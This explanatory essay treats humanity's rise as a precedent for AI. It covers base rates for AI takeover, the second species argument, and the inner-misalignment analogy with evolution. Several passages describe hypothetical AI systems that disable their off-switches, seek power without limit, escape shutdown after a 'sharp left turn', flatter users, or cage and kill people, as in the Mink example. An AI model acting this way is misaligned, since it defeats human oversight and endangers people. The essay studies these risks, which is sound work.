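# The rise of human intelligence as a one-case precedent for AI

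## The rise of humans and the two questions asked of it

Humans (*Homo sapiens*) are a species of ape that began in Africa, spread to every continent and now number more than eight billion. No other animal has changed the land and the other species on it so much in so short a time, and intelligence is at least part of most explanations for this. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to match and then surpass human abilities. Both people who fear that prospect and people who do not have used the human case as evidence of what happens when a new kind of intelligence arrives. They use it to answer two different questions, and facts that matter a great deal to one are often irrelevant to the other.

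### From the first *Homo* to eight billion people

The genus *Homo* includes living humans, its only surviving species, and their closest extinct relatives. *Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem* gives its usual age as two to three million years. *New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia* (Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues, 2025) reports fossils that place *Homo* in the Afar region 2.78 million years ago. It counts as many as four lineages of hominins (apes more closely related to us than to chimpanzees) in eastern Africa between 3.0 and 2.5 million years ago.

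*Homo sapiens* came much later. Genetic estimates place the last common ancestor of living people, Neanderthals and Denisovans (two extinct human groups of Europe and Asia) between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) says *Homo sapiens* was present in Africa by more than 300,000 years ago. The paper also reports jaws, teeth and vertebrae about 773,000 years old from a cave in Casablanca, and interprets them as strong evidence for an African lineage leading to our species. The oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils in eastern Africa come from Omo in Ethiopia. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* gives them a minimum age of 233,000 years, give or take 22,000.

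People left Africa several times. The early departures, some probably around 125,000 years ago, contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of anyone living now. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, trace most of the ancestry of today's Eurasians to a small population that left about 50,000 years ago. Using 479 dated traces of human occupation across Africa, they found that people began to live in a wider range of habitats, from dense forest to desert, from about 70,000 years ago. They suggest that this flexibility is why the later migrants survived where the earlier ones had failed. *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* puts the departure earlier, with non-African lineages emerging 67,000 to 69,000 years ago, while *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3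 Southern Dispersal* places it only within the last 75,000 years. The difference matters for working out whether people reached a region before or after its large animals disappeared.

Farming began around the end of the last ice age. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, reports that the earliest cereals visibly different from their wild forms are 12,000 to 11,000 years old, and that domestication began independently in at least eleven regions. According to *Unravelling domestication*, millet was changing under cultivation in northern China by 6,500 years ago, and rice in central China by about 6,000 years ago. The rise of humans happened once, but farming, one of the steps within it, began many times among people who had no contact with each other.

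Industry, meaning production by machines that run on coal and later on other fuels, began to grow rapidly in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Population grew much faster afterward than before. Our World in Data estimates that there were about 4 million people 12,000 years ago and about 1 billion around 1800. Average growth up to 1700 was 0.04% a year, at which a population doubles in about 1,700 years. According to UN DESA's *A World of 8 Billion*, the second billion took a little over a century. The eighth took twelve years, at a growth rate more than 25 times the old average. The United Nations, in *Day of Eight Billion, 15 November 2022* (2022), dated the eight-billionth person to that day. The Census Bureau, in *World Population Day* (2026), puts the milestone in 2023 and projected a population of 8.2 billion for July 2026.

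What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) treats it as an open question whether the rise of humans came in two jumps, one at farming and one at industry, and whether farming raised the growth rate at all.

### Reference classes and base rates

Suppose a couple want a new kitchen and the builder promises to finish in four weeks. They could go through his plan item by item and judge whether four weeks is enough. Or they could ask how many of his last twenty kitchens finished late. If fourteen did, they should start from a 70% chance that theirs will too, then adjust for anything unusual about their house. The twenty kitchens are a *reference class*, the past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. The 70% is a *base rate*, the share of cases in the reference class that had a given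 outcome.

Much depends on which cases go into the class. If the couple live in a very old house, and the builder has installed only three kitchens in houses like it, they have to choose between twenty loosely similar cases and three closely similar ones.

The counting can be just as simple for large disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills 1% of the world's population within a decade, finds eleven since 1500, and calculates a base rate of 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% lowers the rate to 0.2%.

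No AI system that surpasses people across the board has a track record for forecasters to use. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) calls superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence) "in a real sense unprecedented" but still looks for reference classes, because of research on judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that forecasts based on comparable past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and adjust it. Without a base rate, a person who thinks a disaster is unlikely may write down 1% just because it feels like a small number.

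Freitas-Groff tries several classes, including asteroids and other known threats of extinction, past inventions, faulty products, and the appearance of a species much more intelligent than those before it. His estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. He describes the exercise as rough and notes that the estimate rises as a forecaster puts more weight on what humans did to other animals.

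A range that wide leaves the method open to the charge of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects all the proposed classes, including animal extinctions, because extinction by AI resembles past events far less than even the collapse of the Soviet Union did. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate rests on. This claim is much weaker than the claim that the base rates are right, and easier to defend.

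### In what sense humans are the only case

*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. The chess computer Deep Blue could beat the best human player, but it lacked general intelligence because it could only play chess. People have general intelligence, and by this definition other animals do too, to some extent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, remark that apes presumably have it "despite being bad at spelling", and ask why apes are not the standard. They define it as a matter of degree, the extent to which a being can use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. Neanderthals would surely qualify as well.

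So the claim that humans are the only case holds only for a narrower class, something like general intelligences that went on to reshape the whole Earth. But defining the class this way selects cases by their outcome, so every member reshaped the Earth by definition. Freitas-Groff's criterion, a newly arrived species or genus much more intelligent than its predecessors, avoids this problem because such a species might have changed little. In practice, though, most of the figures he enters under that heading still come from humans.

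Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which to place gorillas, humans and machines. The claim that AI could one day be as far above humans as humans are above gorillas assumes such a scale. Any overall score has to weight an enormous number of goals and environments against each other, they argue, and a different, equally reasonable weighting would give a different ranking. This is a good argument against talk of machines "passing" the human level at some moment. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with gorillas, whose situation does not depend on an overall score. People control the forests gorillas live in because people are better at a few particular things, such as organising in large numbers and making tools and weapons.

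People disagree about how general the AI systems of 2026 are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make occasional errors that few people would make. They therefore see neither one silly mistake nor a high score on an IQ test, where language models can already beat the human average, as strong evidence about generality. Others have argued that such systems are already generally intelligent. A reader at Leiter Reports (2026) objected that the article making this case declined to define general intelligence and in effect tested only whether a system can do many disparate tasks that used to need a person. A critic quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* thought the article too quickly set aside the idea that general intelligence requires agency and autonomy. That objection applies more strongly to a system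 that only answers queries than to one that completes a long task by itself.

### What happened to the others, and what became of the process

The first question is about *incumbents*, the species or groups already established when a more capable *newcomer* appears. As *Homo sapiens* spread, it was the newcomer, and mammoths, Neanderthals and gorillas were incumbents. Mammoths are extinct, and researchers still disagree about how much humans were responsible. Neanderthals no longer exist as a separate population. Gorillas survive, but the future of their forests depends largely on human decisions. If AI systems became the newcomers, humans would be the incumbents, and the question is which of these histories, if any, is a guide to what would follow.

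The comparison depends on which incumbent is chosen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that our position would be closer to that of the other human species than to that of mammoths or lions, because AI systems would compete with people for resources more directly than people compete with elephants. Freitas-Groff largely agreed, but when he looked into it, he found the base rate for human species very unclear.

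The second question is about how humans came to be what they are, and it leaves out the other animals. Natural selection produced humans, much as training produces AI systems. The question is whether the product of such a process ends up wanting what the process rewarded. People now take the place of natural selection in the comparison, since they run the training.

| | Human case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
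| Newcomer | *Homo sapiens* | AI systems more capable than people |
| Incumbents | Mammoths, Neanderthals, gorillas | People |
| Process | Natural selection | Training, which people design and run |
| What the process rewards | Inclusive fitness | A low measured error |
| Product | Humans | AI systems |

Natural selection works on differences between individuals. Offspring inherit some of those differences, and some of the inherited differences lead individuals to have more offspring than others do. Over many generations, the genes behind them become common without anyone planning it.

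Children are not the only route by which genes spread, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Biologists therefore speak of *inclusive fitness*, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition under which a gene for helping relatives spreads:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A helper passes the test by forgoing one child so that a full sister can raise three more, since half of three is more than one, but doing the same for a first cousin fails because one eighth of three is less than one.

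Training starts from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Developers do not set these numbers by hand. They choose a measure of error, which for a language model is at first how badly it predicts the next word in a text. Then they run *gradient descent*, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numbers to reduce a measured error. For each number *w*, the procedure works out how the error *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

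*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

*η* is the step size. Later rounds of training usually work from scores for whole answers or completed tasks. At the end, the developers have a network that does well on their measures, but they have no list of its aims and cannot simply read one off from the numbers.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the aims a system acts on and the aims its makers intended. It can arise when the makers measure the wrong thing. For example, a company that wants truthful answers but trains on customers' ratings may end up with a system that flatters customers. Misalignment can also arise when the measure is sound, if the system learns a different aim that scores equally well during training but leads to different behavior afterwards.

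Natural selection favored traits that spread genes, but humans often pursue other things, sometimes at the expense of having children. Contraception is the standard example. This can be called misalignment only loosely, because natural selection has no intentions. Whether the gap is a warning about AI training depends on how similar training is to natural selection.

Answering one of the two questions does not answer the other. A badly misaligned system might be too weak to displace anyone, and an AI system that did exactly what its makers intended could still push most people aside if its makers were few and wanted that. The evidence for the question about the incumbents is mainly bones, dates and counts of surviving animals, while the second question depends on birth rates, human motives and how developers train their systems.

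## The argument that a more capable species takes control

The shortest argument that people would do badly as incumbents is the *second species argument*, the idea that AI more capable than humans would have the same relation to us as we have to other animals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sums it up in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024): "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." The argument's name dates from 2020, but the comparison is much older.

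### From Butler to the gorilla problem

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter about the rapid progress of machinery. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, quotes his conclusion that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler thought people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he did not expect people to mind. His reasoning, reprinted in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, was that people treat their own animals kindly on the whole, so humans would probably be better off domesticated than wild.

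In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell (2019) quotes in *Human Compatible*, the mathematician Alan Turing had Butler in mind when he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk given on 15 May, Turing (1951) said that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, a "theoretical possibility which is hardly controversial". He said people don't worry about this because they have lived with pigs and rats for a long time without the animals getting much cleverer. He thought machines were a closer danger, and that if they superseded us at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

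Turing's colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge objected in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

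The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the comparison with gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, he wrote, "but we have cleverer brains". In his account, this modest lead gave people language, technology and complex societies, and it compounded as each generation built on the last. He argued that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate would depend in the same way on machines that surpassed us in general intelligence. He also noted that people have the advantage, which gorillas never had, of making the first move.

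Turing had imagined people keeping control of machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. Bostrom challenged this idea in a 2015 talk by asking why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not switched off humanity, since they "certainly had reasons". He argued that they could not because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this than we are.

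The computer scientist Stuart Russell turned the comparison into a research question. His *gorilla problem* is whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" once they share the world with machines much more intelligent than they are. A year later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that people control the world chiefly by coordinating large societies and using advanced technology, and that AI systems will eventually be better at these tasks. If those systems do not want to obey us, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Ngo called this argument plausible but said that it relied on several vague concepts and intuitions, which he tried to replace with something more exact in the rest of his report.

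### The premises and the missing steps

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (x-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) breaks the reasoning into three premises:

1. Humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, humans will no longer control the future, and most of what makes it valuable will be lost.
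3. AI will become that species.

In support of the first premise, AI Impacts observes that when humans and other animals want the same land, the humans tend to get it. It also lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that they dominate moths in any sense. Calculators are better than everyone at arithmetic without dominating anyone. Human control may also owe more to culture and stored knowledge than to individual minds.

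The elephants are evidence against a general law that the more intelligent species rules, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that human abilities, once they reached a certain level, gave humans control. Anyone who defends the narrower claim has to say which abilities those were. Ngo's wording helps because he compares AI systems with people only at the tasks that keep people in charge, which excludes the calculator.

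None of the three premises covers what the more capable species wants, or whether it wants anything. An AI system that only answered questions could outperform people on every test and still control nothing. Ngo concedes that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence.

The argument's largest gap is in the second premise, between losing control and losing what makes the future worth having. If machines come to decide what happens to people, people will be in the position of the gorillas. But that is the position of a gorilla in a well-guarded reserve as well as one whose forest has become farmland. Butler's humans live comfortably under the control of machines. In his sentence about the gorillas, Bostrom says who decides their fate but not what that fate is. He sometimes tells the story more grimly. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of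 Doomsday* reports a version in which one primate dominates the planet and the other is at the edge of annihilation.

One way to close the gap is to argue that disempowerment is itself a loss. Disempowerment means losing control over one's own future, without necessarily dying out, and it is bad for anyone who values running their own affairs, however kind the new rulers are. Russell's phrase "supremacy and autonomy" suggests some sympathy with this view. The argument does not establish AI Impacts' second premise, though. A well-treated humanity that had lost its independence would have lost something important, but many people would still deny that the future had lost *most* of its value.

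The more common way is to add a premise about goals. Carlsmith does this in a footnote, which says that if superintelligent AI systems end up with goals that conflict with human interests, "we won't be able to stop them". AI Impacts treats the version with this premise as a separate argument, about competent agents whose aims differ from ours, and lists separate objections to it. One is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Another is that power takes many forms, and greater competence may not beat all the others. A third is that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, so its supporters need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

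Ngo builds the missing steps into the argument itself. He claims that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, in that they aim at outcomes that are undesirable by our standards and trade off against what we want.
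4. The development of such systems will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The probability of the whole is a product, with each step assessed on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

*P* = *P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1, 2) × *P*(4 | 1, 2, 3)

A reader who gave each of the four steps a probability of 80% would give the whole argument 41%, and one who gave each step 60% would give it 13%. Ngo does not assign probabilities to the steps, but he is most confident of the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second. He worries that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on treating machines like people.

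The human case is evidence mainly for the fourth step. The second and third steps clearly hold for humans, who pursue large-scale goals that often conflict with what gorillas need. Ngo ranks these two steps as the weakest in the argument, and whether they hold for AI systems is a dispute that further study of the human case will not settle.

### Why indifference would be enough

People who hold the argument accept the point behind much of the resistance to it, that a machine would have no reason to hate us. They reply that humans did not hate gorillas either. A speaker interviewed by Big Think says that humans never conspired against gorillas but "just don't care about them enough." The speaker concludes that people will lose if they create an AI that does not care about them and is better at bringing about the future it wants.

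Harm of this kind can be a side effect. Russell imagines asking a superintelligent machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works very well but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. This happens without any hostility to people, because the machine's objective included the oceans but not the air. A system that optimises hard for a few things will often push whatever its makers left out to an extreme. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too.

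Machines could also harm people who get in the way of their objectives. In Russell's example, a machine whose objective is to fetch the coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off-switch. No one has to build in an instinct for self-preservation, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and knowledge are also useful for almost any objective. Russell expects a superintelligent machine to go on acquiring them without limit, and he thinks this would bring it into conflict with humans. If he is right, machines would acquire a substitute for the human drive to survive and thrive from whatever goal they had, even if they inherited nothing like that drive.

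The weak point in this argument is the phrase "without limit". A machine whose goal is to get one cup of coffee would have very little use for a second power station. The reasoning is more convincing for goals that always leave more to do, which is why Ngo specifies large-scale goals and why his doubts about that step matter so much. Some theorems try to show formally that artificial agents are likely to seek power, but Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading ones face five challenges. Russell's reasoning about conflict is therefore plausible, but its conclusion is not yet established.

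Indifference is a better foundation for the argument than rivalry because it doesn't require machines that want to dominate. The argument works if their activities grow large enough to use up things people depend on, and any concern the machines have for people is too weak to stop them. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, assumed rivalry when he wrote in 2017 that if two species both want to be the dominant one, "they are going to have conflict", and he suggested that people should merge with machines to avoid it.

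A friendly manner would be poor evidence that an AI cared about humans. Carlsmith discusses the documentary *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith says that with AI, the machines will wear human costumes, because developers train them to seem human and they may have incentives to seem more human than they are. Unlike the bears, they will also understand us very well, which makes it easier to mistake indifference for affection.

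### Illustration, proof of possibility and base rate

People may bring up chimpanzees or gorillas to illustrate an argument that rests on other grounds, to prove that a takeover is possible, or to estimate how likely one is.

Carlsmith offers the argument as an illustration. He calls it "very far from airtight" and says he uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He raises one of the objections himself. People often compare advanced AI to aliens on their way to Earth, but he notes that in this case "we get to build the aliens". He thinks the argument still works as an *intuition pump*, a thought experiment that makes a conclusion feel natural without proving it. He thinks the fear that we may find ourselves helpless in the power of a new kind of mind is warranted. He regrets how much the argument leaves out, since a new intelligent species would also be something to wonder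 at and treat with care. For a rigorous version, he refers readers to an earlier report, Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which argues from explicit premises about what will happen by 2070.

Describing AI as a more capable species illustrates the argument that it could take control, but can also distort that argument. "Species" suggests creatures that breed, get hungry and defend territory. It also suggests a group with common interests, whereas AI systems may come from rival companies and share no interests.

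Using the human case to prove that a more capable species can take control is more demanding, but one example is enough. Humans came to control animals that were stronger and faster than they were. No one planned it, and the animals could not stop it. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone could never overcome physical strength. For the proof to apply to AI, machines must be able to have whatever abilities gave humans control, and the fact that humans are already in control must not rule out the same outcome. The proof does not show how likely that outcome is.

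People disagree about how much to do if an AI takeover is merely possible. Russell grants that it is "logically possible" for machines to subjugate or eliminate humanity. If that were all we had to go on, he says, the only plausible response would be to try to ban human-level general-purpose AI. He does not want a ban and thinks one very unlikely, so he moves on from the gorilla problem to ask what objectives machines should have. Ngo borrows another of Russell's comparisons, a message announcing that aliens will land within the century. Ngo says we would make an enormous effort to prepare even if we doubted both the message and the aliens' hostility. But he warns against applying this reasoning to a probability of catastrophe far below 1%, because he thinks an estimate that low would probably mean that the concepts and arguments were confused and needed sorting out first.

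A base rate needs more than one case. It requires a set of newcomers chosen without looking at what they later did, a count of what happened to the incumbents, and a reason to think AI belongs in the set. It also requires deciding what to count, because taking control from the incumbents is different from destroying them. Freitas-Groff estimates the two separately for the arrival of a much more intelligent species or genus. His estimates of the share of other species that die out as a result range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. His estimates of the share of their resources that the newcomer captures range from almost nothing to 50%, with an average of 6.0%. He draws on evidence such as megafauna losses after humans arrived, the share of land that humans use, and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds.

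When he combines all his reference classes, the average estimate is 16% to 26% for the share of human resources that AGI would control and at most about 4% for human extinction by 2070. He concludes that loss of control is much more likely than extinction. But the species figures, 6.0% and 6.7%, are close together. The gap comes from other classes, such as the share of resources that governments and corporations control, which averages 20%, and the share of the economy that existing AI could automate, which averages about 30%. Those classes are more useful than the species comparison for estimating the chance of losing control without dying out.

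## The argument that a product departs from the process that made it

The second inference from the human case starts from the gap between what natural selection favoured and what people want, such as food, sex, company and art. Some take this gap as a warning that training an AI system on a measured target may likewise leave it with other aims that happened to produce good scores during training.

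### How selection for one thing produces a desire for another

Natural selection works on what organisms do, whatever their reasons for doing it. A gene that makes its carriers eat ripe fruit will spread if fruit-eaters leave more descendants. The carriers might eat fruit because they like sweet things or because they plan to have as many grandchildren as possible. If both motives lead them to eat the same fruit, selection does not favour one motive over the other.

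*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a good reason why evolution produced likings and pain instead of a desire to spread genes, which would take a lot of thinking to act on. A person who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury all help in the long run. A child would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes the child careful without this reasoning. Avoiding pain is a *proxy*, a goal that is easier to pursue than the real target and usually goes along with it.

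A proxy works only while conditions stay roughly the same. When sugar was scarce, people who sought out sweet food got useful calories, and sex often led to children. Chemistry, factories and modern medicine later let people taste sweetness without calories and have sex without pregnancy. The results could change without any change in people's desires. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, described a small difference in the training environment that "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

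Understanding what evolution selected for has not made people adopt it as their goal. In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why people have any motive besides inclusive fitness, given that human brains can grasp how behaviour affects reproduction. He suggests that a designer who cared only about genes would have grandmothers babysit until they became a net drain on resources and then kill themselves. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, which is far too short a time for that understanding to have shaped our basic drives. That is only part of the answer, because almost nobody who learns the theory now decides to make fitness their goal. Critics dispute how far humans have departed from fitness, given how many of us there are.

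The argument applies these steps to AI. Gradient descent adjusts a network based on what it does, so it may strengthen any aim that leads to high scores. When the system later gains new abilities or works in surroundings unlike those of its training, pursuing that aim no longer achieves the target.

### Training objectives and learned objectives

Hubinger and colleagues' paper gave this idea its standard formal version. It first distinguishes what something is *for* from what it *pursues*. A bottle cap is for keeping water in a bottle, but it pursues nothing. An *optimiser*, in their sense, searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches through settings of a network's numbers. The network it finds may be another optimiser, or it may be more like the bottle cap, a set of fixed responses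 that work well.

In the second case there are two objectives. Developers choose the training objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *base objective*. The network learns the other, which they call the *mesa-objective*. It is what the network itself searches for, and nobody chooses it directly. In their comparison, the base objective of natural selection is inclusive fitness. Plants mostly carry out responses that selection has already tuned, while human brains search for plans that serve their own objectives.

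If *B* is the training objective, *M* the learned objective, *θ* the network's numbers and *π* its behaviour, then the relation is:

*θ*\* = arg max over *θ* of E[*B*(*π*(*θ*))]

*π*(*θ*) = arg max over *π* of E[*M*(*π* | *θ*)]

In the first line, training looks for the numbers whose behaviour scores best, on average, on *B*. In the second, the network is treated as a perfect optimiser for simplicity, so it picks the behaviour that scores best on *M*. *M* does not appear in the first line, so training affects it only through behaviour. Two networks with different learned objectives therefore get the same score if they behave alike in training.

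Suppose developers train an agent to find its way through mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors will do as well in training as one whose goal is to reach red things. The developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may go to a door, or it may fail to navigate the maze. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it will instead find its way to a red object, just as skilfully as before.

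*IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the arguments on both sides, describes a 2022 experiment with a video game called CoinRun. The AI got its reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. This is direct evidence that an AI can keep its skills in new surroundings without pursuing the intended aim. It is weaker evidence for learned objectives in the strict sense, because an agent could run to the end of a level out of habit, without searching through plans.

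Hubinger and colleagues define the *inner alignment problem* as the task of making the learned objective match the training objective. The *outer alignment problem* is the task of choosing a training objective that matches what the developers want. The system that learns to flatter customers is an example of outer misalignment, and the maze agent that runs to red objects is an example of inner misalignment.

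Why would training produce an optimiser at all, when fixed responses might do? Their answer is that fixed responses become expensive as situations become more varied. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible behaviours. Suppose training can supply *P* bits and there are *N* situations that each need different behaviour. Training could spread everything over ready-made responses, which gives *P*/*N* bits per situation. Or it could spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself wherever it is, for a total per situation of:

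(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and building a 10-bit search uses 500 of it. With 10 situations, ready-made responses provide 100 bits per situation and the searching network provides only 60. With 100 situations, ready-made responses provide 10 bits and the searching network provides 15. The paper presents this as a toy model, and no one knows the formula for any actual network. Still, the model explains why people expect the problem mainly in systems that have to handle the full variety of the real world.

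In a footnote, the paper's authors say they do not expect the comparison with evolution to "live up to intense scrutiny". They call it an evocative analogy and, "to some extent", an existence proof. They also note a difference that matters for the toe-stubbing argument. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so a concern for spreading it would have had to be inborn. An AI's training data, however, may contain a good deal about what its developers want.

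### The sharp left turn

The maze agent goes wrong when someone changes the mazes. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a more dramatic change, caused by the AI itself. He expects that at some point a system will begin to do well far outside its training and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He calls this the *sharp left turn*.

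Humans are his main example. They were never selected for skill at building rockets, but they reached the moon using abilities that selection had favoured for other reasons. Meanwhile, the link between human behaviour and fitness weakened. Apes cannot reason about fitness, and they eat because they are hungry. Humans can reason about it, but they still eat because they are hungry or because the food is good. They also invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

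Soares explains the difference by arguing that there are many possible aims but only one way of being right. Accurate reasoning helps an AI with any task it trains on, so very different kinds of training push it towards the same skills. He compares these skills to a well that systems slide into. The purpose a system uses them for is a "free parameter", and he sees no similar force pulling that purpose towards what the developers want. He adds that a capable system, like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, will have a reason to avoid being switched off, and so a reason to get around whatever training made it accept being switched off.

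If this is right, success with weaker systems is not very reassuring. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions in English, let operators remove them from a game, don't strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft* and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AIs keep the habits that make their beliefs accurate but lose their willingness to be shut down. Soares notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to replace hunger with calculations of evolutionary fitness.

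It is hard to name an observation that would count against this view early enough to be useful. Soares admits this and calls it inconvenient. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that AIs passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, but he does not say which levels.

The human case also supports less of the theory than it seems to. Human desires carried over to the modern world quite well. People like sweet food in a supermarket for much the same reasons their ancestors liked it in the wild. But those desires were only ever proxies for fitness, and their match with fitness did not carry over. An AI that had really learned its developers' aim would need some other reason to lose it. Soares suggests the incentive to avoid shutdown, but that comes from an argument about what is useful to any agent, and human eating habits are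 not evidence for or against that argument.

Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that the human leap in ability had causes specific to evolution. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also considers the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly about how closely people will supervise the AI, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

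### Sucralose and the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison between AI training and human evolution the book's central metaphor.

The book imagines two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that because evolution selects only for the spread of genes, humans will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce children. The other expects humans to acquire a mixture of drives that correlated with fitness, and to value those drives for their own sake even after they understand what fitness is. The second alien is right, as *IABIED Book Review* recounts. Humans use contraception, and they eat sucralose,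 a sweetener with no calories.

Yudkowsky and Soares then turn to AI, writing that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that AI developers are in the position of natural selection rather than of an engineer designing a machine from first principles. They guess that today's systems are acquiring odd impulses, a bit like a squirrel's, and that a superintelligence may inherit aims from this stage.

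A fictional chatbot called Mink, trained to keep users engaged, illustrates how strange the results could be. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. With a larger one, it wants to receive meaningless strings of text that set off its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does. In the last version, it prefers angry partners, for no reason that anyone could have foreseen. The simplest version has little to do with the evolution argument, because that Mink wants exactly what its makers rewarded and the fault lies in what they chose to reward.

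The claim about prediction also needs qualifying, because the second alien makes a rather good prediction. It could not have named sucralose, which depended on chemistry that did not exist yet, but it could have said that humans would like sweet things. The example shows that a general tendency may be predictable even when its particular results are not. Failing to foresee a particular result is harmless when the result is a sweetener, but might not be safe when it is what a superintelligence does with its preferences.

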